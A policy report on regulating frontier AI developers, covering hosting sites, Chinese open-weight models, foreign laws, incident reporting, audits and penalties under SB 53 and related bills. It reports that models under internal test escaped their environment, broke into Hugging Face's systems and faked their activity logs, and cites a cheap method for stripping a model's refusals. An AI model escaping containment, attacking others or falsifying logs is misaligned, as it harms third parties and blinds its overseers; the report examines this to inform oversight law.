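A government could forbid hosting sites from offering a frontier model unless its developer has published a safety framework. In the closest attempt so far, Berlin's data protection authority used the EU's Digital Services Act to report DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as unlawful. Such a notice does not compel removal, but the platform has to assess it and may become liable if it leaves illegal content online. A regulator could try the same with Hugging Face, though it would have to argue that weights published in breach of the AI Act are illegal content. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from most liability for what users post, but it is unsettled whether that protection covers model weights.

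Regulating hosting sites gives only weak control over models because users can get copies elsewhere, such as from ModelScope, a large hosting site run by Alibaba, or directly from one another. A cautious host might also remove harmless models to avoid trouble, which would hurt researchers more than criminals.

The law could reach these models through the cloud companies that host them. Amazon, for example, sells access to DeepSeek and Qwen models that run on its own servers. A cloud company can filter requests, watch for misuse and cut off customers, which restores some of the protection lost when a developer releases its weights. There are few such companies, and regulators can reach their offices and money. But a strict duty on them would make hosted models more expensive, and some customers would then run the weights themselves with no filter.

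**Companies that deploy a model.** A law could require a business to test an open-weight model before building it into a product, or to use only models whose developers have a safety framework. The business knows what the product is for, so it can test for the errors that matter to its customers. It is poorly equipped to test whether the model can help someone make biological weapons, and a product such as a hotel chatbot is unlikely to give that help. If every deployer had to run the same expensive tests, hundreds of companies would repeat work that the developer could do once.

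Requiring disclosure is less burdensome. In November 2026 three people told Reuters that the Trump administration was considering making companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). The Treasury and the White House science office had discussed the plan, but it was unclear whether it would become a formal rule. Customers would learn where a model came from but not whether anyone had tested it for severe risks.

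None of these routes stops a criminal who has already downloaded the weights. They influence the developer only if it cares about losing hosts, cloud sales or business customers.

### The House report on Chinese models

On 20 November 2026 two Republican committee chairs in the US House of Representatives, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, published the results of an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The investigation began in April and covered the models' origin, training and possible use of distillation (House Select Committee on China, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models*, 2026). The chairs compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove such equipment.

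The investigators' three case studies resemble the San Francisco company in the example above:

- Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts.
- DoorDash, a food delivery company, has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimates that replacing one of them could take six months, but that it could drop most of the others almost immediately.
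- Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a base model from Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model.

IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none. A regulator therefore has no contract to inspect and no payment to freeze. The lack of any agreement or payment also weakens the argument that the developer deliberately did business in California, where the companies are based.

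The report makes twelve recommendations. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists the main ones:

- build an American open-weight AI initiative;
- set a standard for recording where models come from;
- create an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product;
- bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure;
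- evaluate Chinese models systematically.

The case for a bill of materials is good on its own. Buyers of Composer 2 could ask whether Moonshot had tested its model for severe risks only if they knew that Moonshot was involved. Officials can also evaluate models systematically without the developer's consent, which would supply some of the information that a developer without a framework withholds.

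The evidence of danger is strongest for cyberattacks. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) relays a finding that someone could reduce the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest open model from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. This is a good reason to make Z.ai test its models before release, but a weaker reason to stop Airbnb from summarising support calls with Alibaba's Qwen, since criminals can download Z.ai's weights whichever model Airbnb uses. The chairs object to such business use more because of dependence and hidden behaviour in the models than because of catastrophic misuse. According to IANS, they accept that user data is much less likely to reach China when a company runs the models on American servers.

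### Exclusion from public contracts

Governments already exercise their power as customers by restricting official use of foreign models. Christakis and Raj list restrictions on DeepSeek at the US Department of Defense, NASA, the Department of Energy and Congress, and device bans in countries including Australia, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and Canada. These bans are easy to impose because a government doesn't need jurisdiction over a developer to stop buying its product or using it on official devices.

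The House report would also cover contractors' work, as well as the government's own systems, with what Bot Mutiny calls a narrow waiver process. A contractor that used Composer 2 to write software for a federal agency might break the rule without knowing it. The chairs themselves say that no American open-weight model matches the Chinese ones on price and performance, so contractors would also have to pay more for American models or accept weaker ones.

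These bans are a fundamentally flawed way to obtain safety frameworks because they depend on the developer's nationality. DeepSeek's new risk policy would not get it back onto government devices, and Mistral could go on selling to the US government with no published framework. Chinese developers cannot escape the bans by improving their safety practices, so the bans give them no reason to improve. An agency could instead require vendors to name the models in their products and link to each developer's framework. That would put pressure on both Mistral and Alibaba, and the waiver process could include the same condition.

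By mid-October 2026 the United States had chosen procurement bans, technical defences and support for American competitors over a general ban on Chinese open-weight models, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). Z.ai is already on the Commerce Department's Entity List, but that list restricts American exports to the company, and Americans can still download Z.ai's weights.

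### What China requires of its own developers

Beijing can inspect a Chinese laboratory, summon its managers and shut down its service. If Chinese law already required thorough safety testing, foreign governments would have less need to regulate these developers themselves. The main rules are as follows:

| Rule | In force since | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures for generative AI services | August 2023 | Security assessment and registration before launching a public service that could influence opinion |
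| Measures for ethics review in science and technology | December 2023 | Ethics committees for organisations doing sensitive research, including in AI |
| Labelling measures | September 2025 | Visible labels on AI-generated content, and hidden ones in the file's metadata |
| National standard on generative AI security | November 2025 | Tests for 31 listed risks, which regulators use when they review a service |
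| Amended Cybersecurity Law | January 2026 | A general commitment by the state to monitor AI risks and improve ethics rules |

The Interim Measures are stricter than anything in California in that a company must satisfy officials, who can turn it down, before it offers a chatbot to the Chinese public. In practice, the company gives them test results and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and its model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer.

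Most of the 31 risks concern political content, discrimination, unfair business practices, and violations of privacy or other personal rights. The committee that wrote the 2024 version of the standard also asked providers to watch for long-term dangers, such as AI that deceives people or helps make biological weapons, but it set no test for these dangers. More recent rule-making has focused on other risks. In December 2025, the internet regulator proposed rules on chatbots that imitate human companions, which deal mainly with emotional dependence and the protection of children.

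Non-binding documents come closer to covering what a safety framework would. Version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which official bodies published in September 2025, covers loss of control and the misuse of AI to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a more detailed template for a framework that year, with thresholds that a developer could copy. The industry commitments that DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai signed include testing and risk baselines. None of these documents requires a company to publish a framework, and a company that ignores them faces no set penalty.

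### Whether Chinese rules can replace a published framework

Supporters of the Chinese system can reasonably argue that a framework under SB 53 can be almost empty and no Californian official can stop a launch, while a Chinese developer has to pass an examination by a government it cannot risk defying. Chinese officials may also make demands about severe risks in private, without foreigners hearing of them. DeepSeek's rumoured evaluation in 2025 is consistent with that.

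But the known Chinese rules don't serve the same purpose. The examination concentrates on what a chatbot says to the Chinese public, so a model can pass it while being very good at breaking into computers. Z.ai operates under these rules, yet its GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks that SaferAI gave it. The Interim Measures also exclude models not offered to the public in mainland China, so a developer could release weights only to foreigners and skip the assessment. Even when a developer registers its chatbot, the registered service can include filters that don't come with the downloaded weights.

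The internet regulator publishes lists of registered services but not their test results. An outsider can learn that a service passed, but not whether anyone tested the model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon or what result would have stopped its release.

DeepSeek's December policy covers severe risks and release conditions that the rules don't, which is further evidence of a gap in the rules. Chinese law may still have influenced the policy, since DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, the same minimum as in the 2023 ethics measures. But those measures also call for members from outside the organisation, whereas DeepSeek's policy provides for outside experts only when necessary.

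China's government has its own reasons to encourage open weights. The House Homeland Security Committee quotes a State Council instruction to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", but adds that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreigners' access to the most advanced models. Such a restriction might reduce the number of dangerous weights that reach other countries, but foreign governments cannot rely on it, because Beijing could just as easily be acting for trade reasons as for safety.

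### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Like California's SB 53, it uses a compute threshold, and like EU law, it places duties on foreign companies. It applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users, so its territorial reach is clearer than SB 53's.

South Korea's act requires developers of the most advanced systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. These duties apply to systems trained with at least 10^26 FLOP that also meet other criteria, such as using the most advanced technology. The act does not require developers to publish what they send, so the ministry might have a risk assessment that the public never sees.

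A foreign company with no Korean office must appoint a representative there if it passes any of several thresholds. These include worldwide revenue of 1 trillion won (about $700 million) in the previous year, 10 billion won (about $7 million) in revenue from AI services, or an average of one million daily users in Korea. The Shanghai laboratory in the worked example would almost certainly need a representative. Its revenue of $600 million is below the first threshold, but an AI company of that size would easily pass the second. The safety duties would also apply to it if its model met the other criteria. If it failed to appoint a representative, the ministry would have nobody in Korea to contact about those duties.

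The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. That would not worry any company that can afford a training run of 10^26 FLOP. When DeepSeek yielded to the Korean privacy authority in 2025, it wanted its app back in the country's app stores, but a developer that only publishes weights has no app that could be removed from them.

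The compute threshold also excludes most of the models that attackers can download. In late September and early October 2026, hackers broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the hackers used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running at least partly on a DeepSeek model. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3% of the computing power at which South Korea's safety duties begin.

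## How a regulator finds, checks and punishes a developer

Foreign developers can escape a safety law, but a company in San Francisco can also ignore SB 53 if officials don't know it has trained a frontier model, can't tell whether it follows its framework, or can fine it only an amount it would barely notice.

### Finding a developer that publishes nothing

A company does not have to tell California that it has become a large frontier developer. The state finds out when the company publishes a framework or sends in its first report, so officials get no notice from a company that does neither.

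New York and Illinois will close part of this gap on 1 January 2027, when large frontier developers must start filing disclosure statements. New York's new office will publish a list of the companies that have filed, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A privately held company must name all owners who hold at least 5% of it or did in the past five years, while a listed company must name only owners of 50% or more. In Illinois, developers must file again whenever a model changes hands or the information changes materially, according to Levi and colleagues.

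Ownership details could help officials decide whether to add a parent company's revenue to a start-up's. But a start-up that considers itself independent will not file, and New York's list will not show who is missing. The list may be mainly useful for comparison with Epoch AI's published estimates of who has trained the largest models. If a well-known developer appears in those estimates but not on New York's list, a journalist or an official can ask why.

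Very large training runs are also hard to hide physically. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and developers typically get around 40% of that. To finish 10^26 operations in 90 days, a company would need about 32,000 of these chips, which would draw roughly 45 megawatts with cooling and other equipment. Chip sellers, cloud companies and electricity suppliers would know about a customer of that size. A run the size of GLM-5's would need only about 2,200 chips and would be much easier to miss.

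None of the three state laws requires those suppliers to tell a regulator what they know. President Biden's 2023 executive order directed the Commerce Department to collect reports on training runs above 10^26 FLOP and on large computing clusters, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A developer that sells in Europe must notify the European Commission, which has no duty to share that notification with California.

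California may improve its definitions. SB 53 requires a yearly reassessment, first due by 1 January 2027, that must consider how easily outsiders can verify that a company is covered, according to the law's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

### What developers must report about themselves

Once officials know about a developer, most of what they learn still comes from the developer. All three states require reports of critical safety incidents, but the deadlines differ:

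| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Clock starts when the developer | Discovers the incident | Determines that it occurred, or has facts that support a reasonable belief | Has facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Report goes to | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |

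The start of the reporting period may matter as much as its length. A company in California could investigate for a month and argue that it "discovered" the incident only when the investigation ended. That argument would be harder to make in New York or Illinois, where the period starts as soon as the facts support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred.

Large developers already have to send California confidential summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. New York will require these summaries too, but on a fixed schedule of every three months.

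California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and its Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised, combined information, starting in 2027. New York's first such report is due in 2028. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review the reports it receives but gives it no express power to inspect a company or test a model. California's attorney general can use general subpoena powers, but an investigator needs some reason to start looking.

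### Whistleblowers

An employee can supply that reason by telling officials about a test the company skipped or a report it never sent. SB 53 forbids frontier developers of any size from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to act.

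If an employee shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A court can make the company pay a successful employee's legal fees. Large developers must run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and show the reports to officers and directors every quarter.

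SB 53 gives special whistleblower protection only to covered employees, meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who works on training software and sees an alarming test result may not qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes this narrow eligibility to late amendments. The definition is a particular problem at developers with no safety framework, because they may also have no safety staff, and then the special protection covers nobody there.

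California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees, but only when they report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law. Many dangers at a company below the revenue threshold would break no law, so it wouldn't protect employees who report them.

Illinois has a similar rule for covered employees. The RAISE Act has none, as Morrison Foerster points out, but New York's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a substantial and specific danger to public safety. A worker in New York may therefore be better protected than one in California.

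### Audits and verification bodies

Audits take place on a schedule, so they don't depend on a whistleblower willing to risk a career. From 2028, Illinois will require every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety and will check the developer's internal controls and its compliance with the act. According to Levi and colleagues, the auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain each deviation and recommend improvements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy with a summary and to send the report to the state.

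California has regulated AI auditors but does not require developers to hire them. Governor Newsom signed AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. The law bars anyone from selling audits of an AI developer's compliance with state law after 1 January 2029 unless they have joined a public register (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). A registered auditor may not audit its own work, or assign an audit to anyone who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous 12 months. The public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register.

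The final version of AB 1405 forbids individual auditors to seek or accept a job with the company only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor who hopes to be hired later has a reason to be lenient. An earlier version would also have stopped auditors from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025).

The second law, SB 813, concerns independent verification organisations, auditors that the state recognises as expert in assessing AI risks. California must publish criteria for choosing them by 1 January 2028. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods. The organisations may accept payment from the company they assess, but the fee may not depend on the result, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The law states that no developer has to use one, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s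 Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the scheme a voluntary framework.

Earlier versions gave developers more reason to volunteer. One would have made courts in injury lawsuits presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. Under the final text, an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but does not decide it. This is better for claimants, who would otherwise have had to overcome a certificate that the defendant had paid for, but it gives a developer with no framework little reason to invite an inspection.

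The draft Great American AI Act would go further than any of these laws, because its licensed verifiers would check large developers twice a year and judge whether their safeguards were adequate. The available checks compare as follows:

| Check | Must a large developer undergo it? | Starts | Measured against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to California | Yes | 2026 | The developer's own account |
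| Audit in Illinois | Yes, every year | 2028 | The act and the developer's framework |
| Registered auditor (AB 1405) | No | 2029 | State law and the developer's internal protocols |
| Verification organisation (SB 813) | No | After the state publishes criteria, due by 2028 | Methods that the organisation proposes |
| Licensed verifier (federal draft) | Yes, every six months | Not law | Legal duties and adequacy of safeguards |

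Auditors in any field may hesitate to embarrass a client they want to keep. Auditors of AI developers also need the developer's own models and records to examine what happened. When METR investigated OpenAI's security incident of July 2026, it used about $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI provided free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). It also used a model from the same family as those involved in the incident. This doesn't show that METR's findings were biased, and METR reported facts that embarrassed OpenAI. But few non-profits could spend that much on one investigation without the company's help, and a less cooperative company could refuse to provide it.

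### When the company's own document is the yardstick

A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with accounting rules that somebody else wrote. An auditor in Illinois will compare much of a developer's conduct with a framework that the developer wrote. What the audit can establish depends on how precise that document is, as three invented sentences show:

| Sentence in the framework | What an auditor can establish | What remains unknown |
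|---|---|---|
| "We consult outside experts where appropriate." | Whether staff have records of any consultation | Whether the company needed more advice |
| "We test every new model for help with biological weapons before release." | Whether a test took place before the release date | Whether the test was good enough to find the danger |
| "We will not release a model that scores above 60% on test T without safeguard S." | The score, the date and whether the safeguard was working | Whether a model that scores 59% is safe |

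However precisely a framework is worded, the auditor can confirm only that the company followed its own rules. A company with a weak framework and careful record-keeping could therefore get a better report than one with a demanding framework that it sometimes failed to meet. Readers who saw only the summary might misjudge which company was safer.

AB 1405 has the same limitation. An auditor must report whether the company has "implemented and adhered to internal safety standards and protocols", and must describe any important gaps in the evidence or in the auditor's access to systems. The second requirement stops a company from showing an auditor only harmless files and then advertising a clean result.

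Auditing a large developer with no framework is simple. Illinois law requires a framework, so the auditor would record its absence as a deviation. But anyone could find that out from the company's website. An audit is most useful when a framework contains specific promises that outsiders cannot check.

California considered giving auditors standards to apply. The July 2026 version of SB 813 would have set up a state commission to publish a minimum compliance standard and a more demanding "advanced safety standard", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The final law dropped both standards. The state must still consider existing standards when it writes its criteria, but those criteria determine who may call itself a verification organisation, not how safe a model has to be.

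Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that safety audits work best against a defined set of expectations, and called the two Californian laws a small step in that direction. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, however, opposed AB 1405 in 2025, arguing that AI auditing lacked common standards, rules of professional conduct and enough resources. AB 1405 itself supplies some rules of conduct. Without common standards, a clean audit should not be treated as proof of safety, but audits are still worth having because an auditor can find out whether a promised test took place.

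Anthropic has proposed a way for outside evaluators to do more before common standards exist. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, evaluators would see the developer's unredacted risk report, use its most capable models and question its staff. They would then publish a review saying whether they disagreed with the company's estimate of the risk. Because they would use their own judgement in place of a common standard, two competent evaluators might disagree, but the public would at least get an opinion from someone who did not write the framework.

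### The incidents that nobody had to report

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing internally left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within days. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell the state, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, although incident reporting might seem designed for such an event. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local.

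SB 53 recognises only four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour.

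The break-in caused no known injury, so OpenAI's loss of control over its models was not enough. The break-in also fell far short of the scale of a catastrophic risk as the state laws define it.

The clause on deception comes closest to applying. Mission Local reports that METR found the AI agents had faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI could argue that this happened during an evaluation and that cheating on a test did not materially raise the risk of a catastrophe. California could have replied that the evaluation was designed to measure hacking ability, and that models which hide their actions from their developer while attacking another company show a higher risk. The state did not make that argument, and the clause's wording supports either side.

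A narrow definition of a reportable incident saves officials from reading hundreds of reports about minor faults. But if it covers only deaths and injuries, they may learn of a problem only after it has hurt someone. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses because these are far more common than crashes and often have the same causes. Shorter deadlines would not have helped here, since no deadline applies to an event outside the definition.

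Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, blames the choice of a narrower law and says Newsom was wrong to veto his earlier bill, SB 1047, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). SB 1047 would probably have covered the break-in. It would have required a report within 72 hours when a model acted on its own, or when technical controls critically failed, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been injured. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the risk had increased.

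OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California on 21 August to strengthen it. According to Constantin, OpenAI was the first major laboratory to seek changes to the law. It wants developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. Its proposed definition of a serious incident covers conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information.

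The change in the definition matters more than the extension to models in development. SB 53 already provides for incidents inside a company, because every report must state whether the incident involved internal use. OpenAI's wording would remove the need for an injury, and the word "could" might also cover some failed attempts. But the wording would not cover a model that deceived its developer or escaped its test environment without threatening another organisation's data.

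By late August, OpenAI had announced that its unreleased model Astra had reached a critical safety threshold and might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, according to Fortune (2026). The company paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls. A law that applied to models only at launch would not have covered that period.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that SB 53 was meant to produce evidence on which later laws could build. If so, California needs fuller reporting of serious incidents. The July break-in produced such evidence only because OpenAI chose to disclose it. A developer that publishes nothing about safety is less likely to disclose such an incident.

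### Maximum penalties

If officials do find a violation, the most they can impose varies enormously:

| Law | Maximum penalty | Example |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.2% of $500 million in revenue |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones | 0.2%, then 0.6%, of $500 million |
| New York, no disclosure statement | $1,000 a day plus unpaid contributions to running costs | $365,000 a year plus contributions |
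| Illinois, SB 315 | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones | 0.2%, then 0.6%, of $500 million |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | €300 million for a company with €10 billion in turnover |
| Draft Great American AI Act | $1 million per violation per day | $365 million for one violation lasting a year |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 30 million won | About $20,000 |

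The state penalties were once higher. Morrison Foerster explains that New York's legislature cut its maximums from $10 million and $30 million. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by technology companies weakened SB 53 before it passed.

A state can fine a company more than once. Suppose the company with $600 million in revenue and no framework also launched two frontier models in 2026 without transparency reports. California could seek up to $3 million for the missing framework and the two missing reports, which is 0.5% of the company's revenue. The attorney general might argue that each day without a framework is a separate violation, but SB 53 doesn't specify this. The federal draft explicitly counts each day as a separate violation, which makes it far more expensive to leave a violation uncorrected.

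### When ignoring the law would pay

Economists compare the cost of obeying a law with the expected penalty for breaking it:

expected penalty = chance of punishment × size of penalty

The chance of punishment is the chance that officials notice the violation, bring a case and win. Suppose a company has $10 billion in revenue and would spend $3 million a year on writing a framework and doing what it says. If the only risk is one maximum penalty, the sums are as follows:

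| Law | Maximum for one violation lasting a year | Expected penalty at a 5% chance | Chance at which obeying becomes cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | $50,000 | None |
| EU AI Act | $300 million | $15 million | 1% |
| Federal draft | $365 million | $18.25 million | 0.8% |

Under SB 53, the company would save money by ignoring the law even if it were certain to pay the fine. Under the other two laws, a small risk of the maximum fine would be enough to make it comply, but regulators seldom impose the maximum. If the European Commission's fine were $15 million, the risk of paying it would have to be 20% to make the company comply.

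Safety duties can also cost much more than $3 million. If the company had to delay a launch by several weeks to follow its framework, and lost $200 million in sales as a result, it would expect to gain by breaking the rule unless the chance of a maximum European fine exceeded 67%. Even a large fine may therefore fail to protect the public when a company most wants to release a model.

The chance of punishment depends on the type of violation. Anyone can see that a company has not published a framework, so the main uncertainty is whether the state will sue. A company that publishes a framework but quietly skips a test is much harder to catch. Suppose officials have a 90% chance of noticing a missing framework and a 10% chance of noticing a skipped test, and a 50% chance of suing and winning once they notice either one. If the penalty for each violation is $1 million, the expected penalty is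 $450,000 for the missing framework and $50,000 for the skipped test. Audits and whistleblowers raise the second figure by making officials more likely to notice the skipped test.

A violation can cost a developer more than the fine. Business contracts often require a supplier to obey the law, and a customer may be able to end the contract if the supplier doesn't. If the $600 million company earned half its revenue from businesses and lost 2% of that revenue, it would lose $6 million a year, six times California's maximum fine for one violation. A lawsuit by the attorney general could also worry investors and insurers, or supply evidence for people who sue after an accident. California could probably also ask a court to order compliance under its Unfair Competition Law, so the company might not be able to pay a fine and carry on as before.

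These other consequences are most serious for companies that sell to cautious customers. They are much milder for a developer that gives away its weights. Airbnb and DoorDash, for example, had no contract with their Chinese model developers to cancel. Missing paperwork alone may also do little harm to a developer's reputation. Mistral and Z.ai kept launching models long after they missed the Seoul deadline, though neither had a court ruling against it.

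### SB 53's first year

As of early December 2026, California's attorney general has taken no publicly known enforcement action under SB 53, such as a lawsuit, settlement or fine.

The closest thing to a test case began in February, when a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that a violation could cost the company millions of dollars, though SB 53 limits the penalty to $1 million per violation. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53 and similar laws.

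The lack of public cases doesn't show that every large developer has complied. Eleven months is a short time to investigate a complicated company and bring a case, and the attorney general may be investigating in private. The accusation against OpenAI also doesn't show that SB 53 is reaching developers without a framework, because the watchdog could make it only after OpenAI had published commitments to compare with its conduct.

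Wiener said in early 2026 that it was too soon to judge the law. He also predicted that compulsory outside audits might return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*. AB 1, the December bill that would lower SB 53's compute threshold, would also give the law "embedded evaluators and actual enforcement", in Mowshowitz's summary. Embedded evaluators would be outsiders working inside a developer who could notice a skipped test months before an annual auditor arrived. The state's Department of Justice is co-sponsoring the bill, which suggests that the people who enforce SB 53 want stronger tools. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) notes that the Great American AI Act, if Congress passed it as drafted, could conflict with some of the testing rules California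 is now considering.

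## How much the law should prescribe

AB 1 would help California enforce SB 53, but it would also move some decisions about safety from developers to the state. Californian lawmakers have argued since 2024 about how far to shift those decisions, and their bills cover most of the options.

### Five options, from lightest to heaviest

The company in the earlier worked example has $600 million in revenue, spends $250 million a year on AI development, has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and has no safety framework. Suppose its managers also do not want to write a good one.

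| Option | Who decides what is safe enough | Example | What the company has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure only | The company | SB 53's launch report for smaller frontier developers | Publish the required facts truthfully |
| Self-written framework | The company, which must then keep its word | SB 53 for large developers | Publish a framework, however vague, and follow it |
| Baseline standard | The state, for the minimum | California's November 2026 recommendations | Meet the minimum, whatever its own framework says |
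| Approval | The state, model by model | China's rules for public chatbots | Wait for permission before training or release |
| Direct limits | The state, for the pace of development | SB 27 | Keep its AI research below a ceiling |

A disclosure law changes a company's behaviour only if customers, investors or officials react to what they read. A company that has to report its tests for biological risks can write that it ran none. It also has a reason not to start testing, because it would have to publish any bad results. A duty to write and follow a framework adds little if the company commits to little in it.

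A baseline standard closes that loophole for whatever it covers. Lawmakers can write it as a precise rule, like a speed limit, or as a general duty, like the duty to drive carefully. An inspector can easily check whether a model's score on a named test is below a fixed limit, but the company could train its model to do badly on that test, and researchers may have a better one within a year. A duty to take reasonable care stays useful as tests improve, but the company would argue that its minimal effort was reasonable, and nobody would know whether it was until a court ruled.

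American meat plants work under a mixture of these approaches. Since the late 1990s each plant has had to write its own plan for controlling hazards, while government inspectors work on site and the Department of Agriculture sets limits for salmonella. In 2001 a federal appeals court held that the department could not shut a plant merely for exceeding the salmonella limit, because the statute covered insanitary conditions in the plant and the bacteria could have arrived with the meat. A state that wants to enforce a baseline for AI should therefore put a clear power to do so in the statute.

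Requiring approval changes who suffers from delay. Under a baseline standard, a company can launch when it thinks it complies, and officials have to catch it if it doesn't, whereas under an approval system it has to wait until they are satisfied. Sam Altman proposed a similar system to a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023, with an agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability. Officials usually get more blame for approving a dangerous product than for holding up a harmless one, so they may be slow. The case for prior approval is much stronger for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them after release.

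Direct limits apply even to a company whose models pass every test. They make sense if the danger comes from how fast the whole field is moving, particularly if AI systems start to design their own successors (what engineers call recursive self-improvement, or RSI) faster than people can check them.

### SB 1047 and the reasons for its veto

SB 1047, the bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to write their own safety framework and also meet baseline requirements. It would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, protect the model from theft and be able to shut down every copy under its control. *California could be the first state to require standards for powerful AI models* (Myrow, 2024) described the bill as requiring companies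 to test large models to make sure they don't harm people.

SB 1047's most important clause would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. SB 53 has no such ban. The reluctant company could have written a weak protocol under SB 1047 too, but the attorney general could have argued that the release itself was illegal.

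Meta, Google and OpenAI opposed the bill. Critics feared that it would discourage companies from publishing their models' weights, because they would remain responsible for versions that others had modified at low cost.

In his veto message of 29 September 2024, Newsom objected that SB 1047 could give the public "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models, because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. Later evidence partly supports him. By the usual formula, training GLM-5 took about 7% of the computing power at which SB 1047 would have applied, and Epoch AI's researchers got its successor, GLM-5.3, to build working browser exploits. But his objection applies at least as strongly to SB 53, which he later signed, because it has the same threshold of 10^26 operations and adds a revenue test.

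He also complained that SB 1047 ignored where a company used a model and applied strict standards even to basic functions. That would be a good objection to a law about hiring software, where the danger depends on the use. It is weaker when the danger is weapons, because a developer that releases a general-purpose model can't know whether a user will want help writing a memo or making a pathogen.

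Newsom's last complaint was that the bill was not based on an empirical analysis of AI systems and their capabilities. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and asked experts for advice on what to do instead.

### Trust but verify

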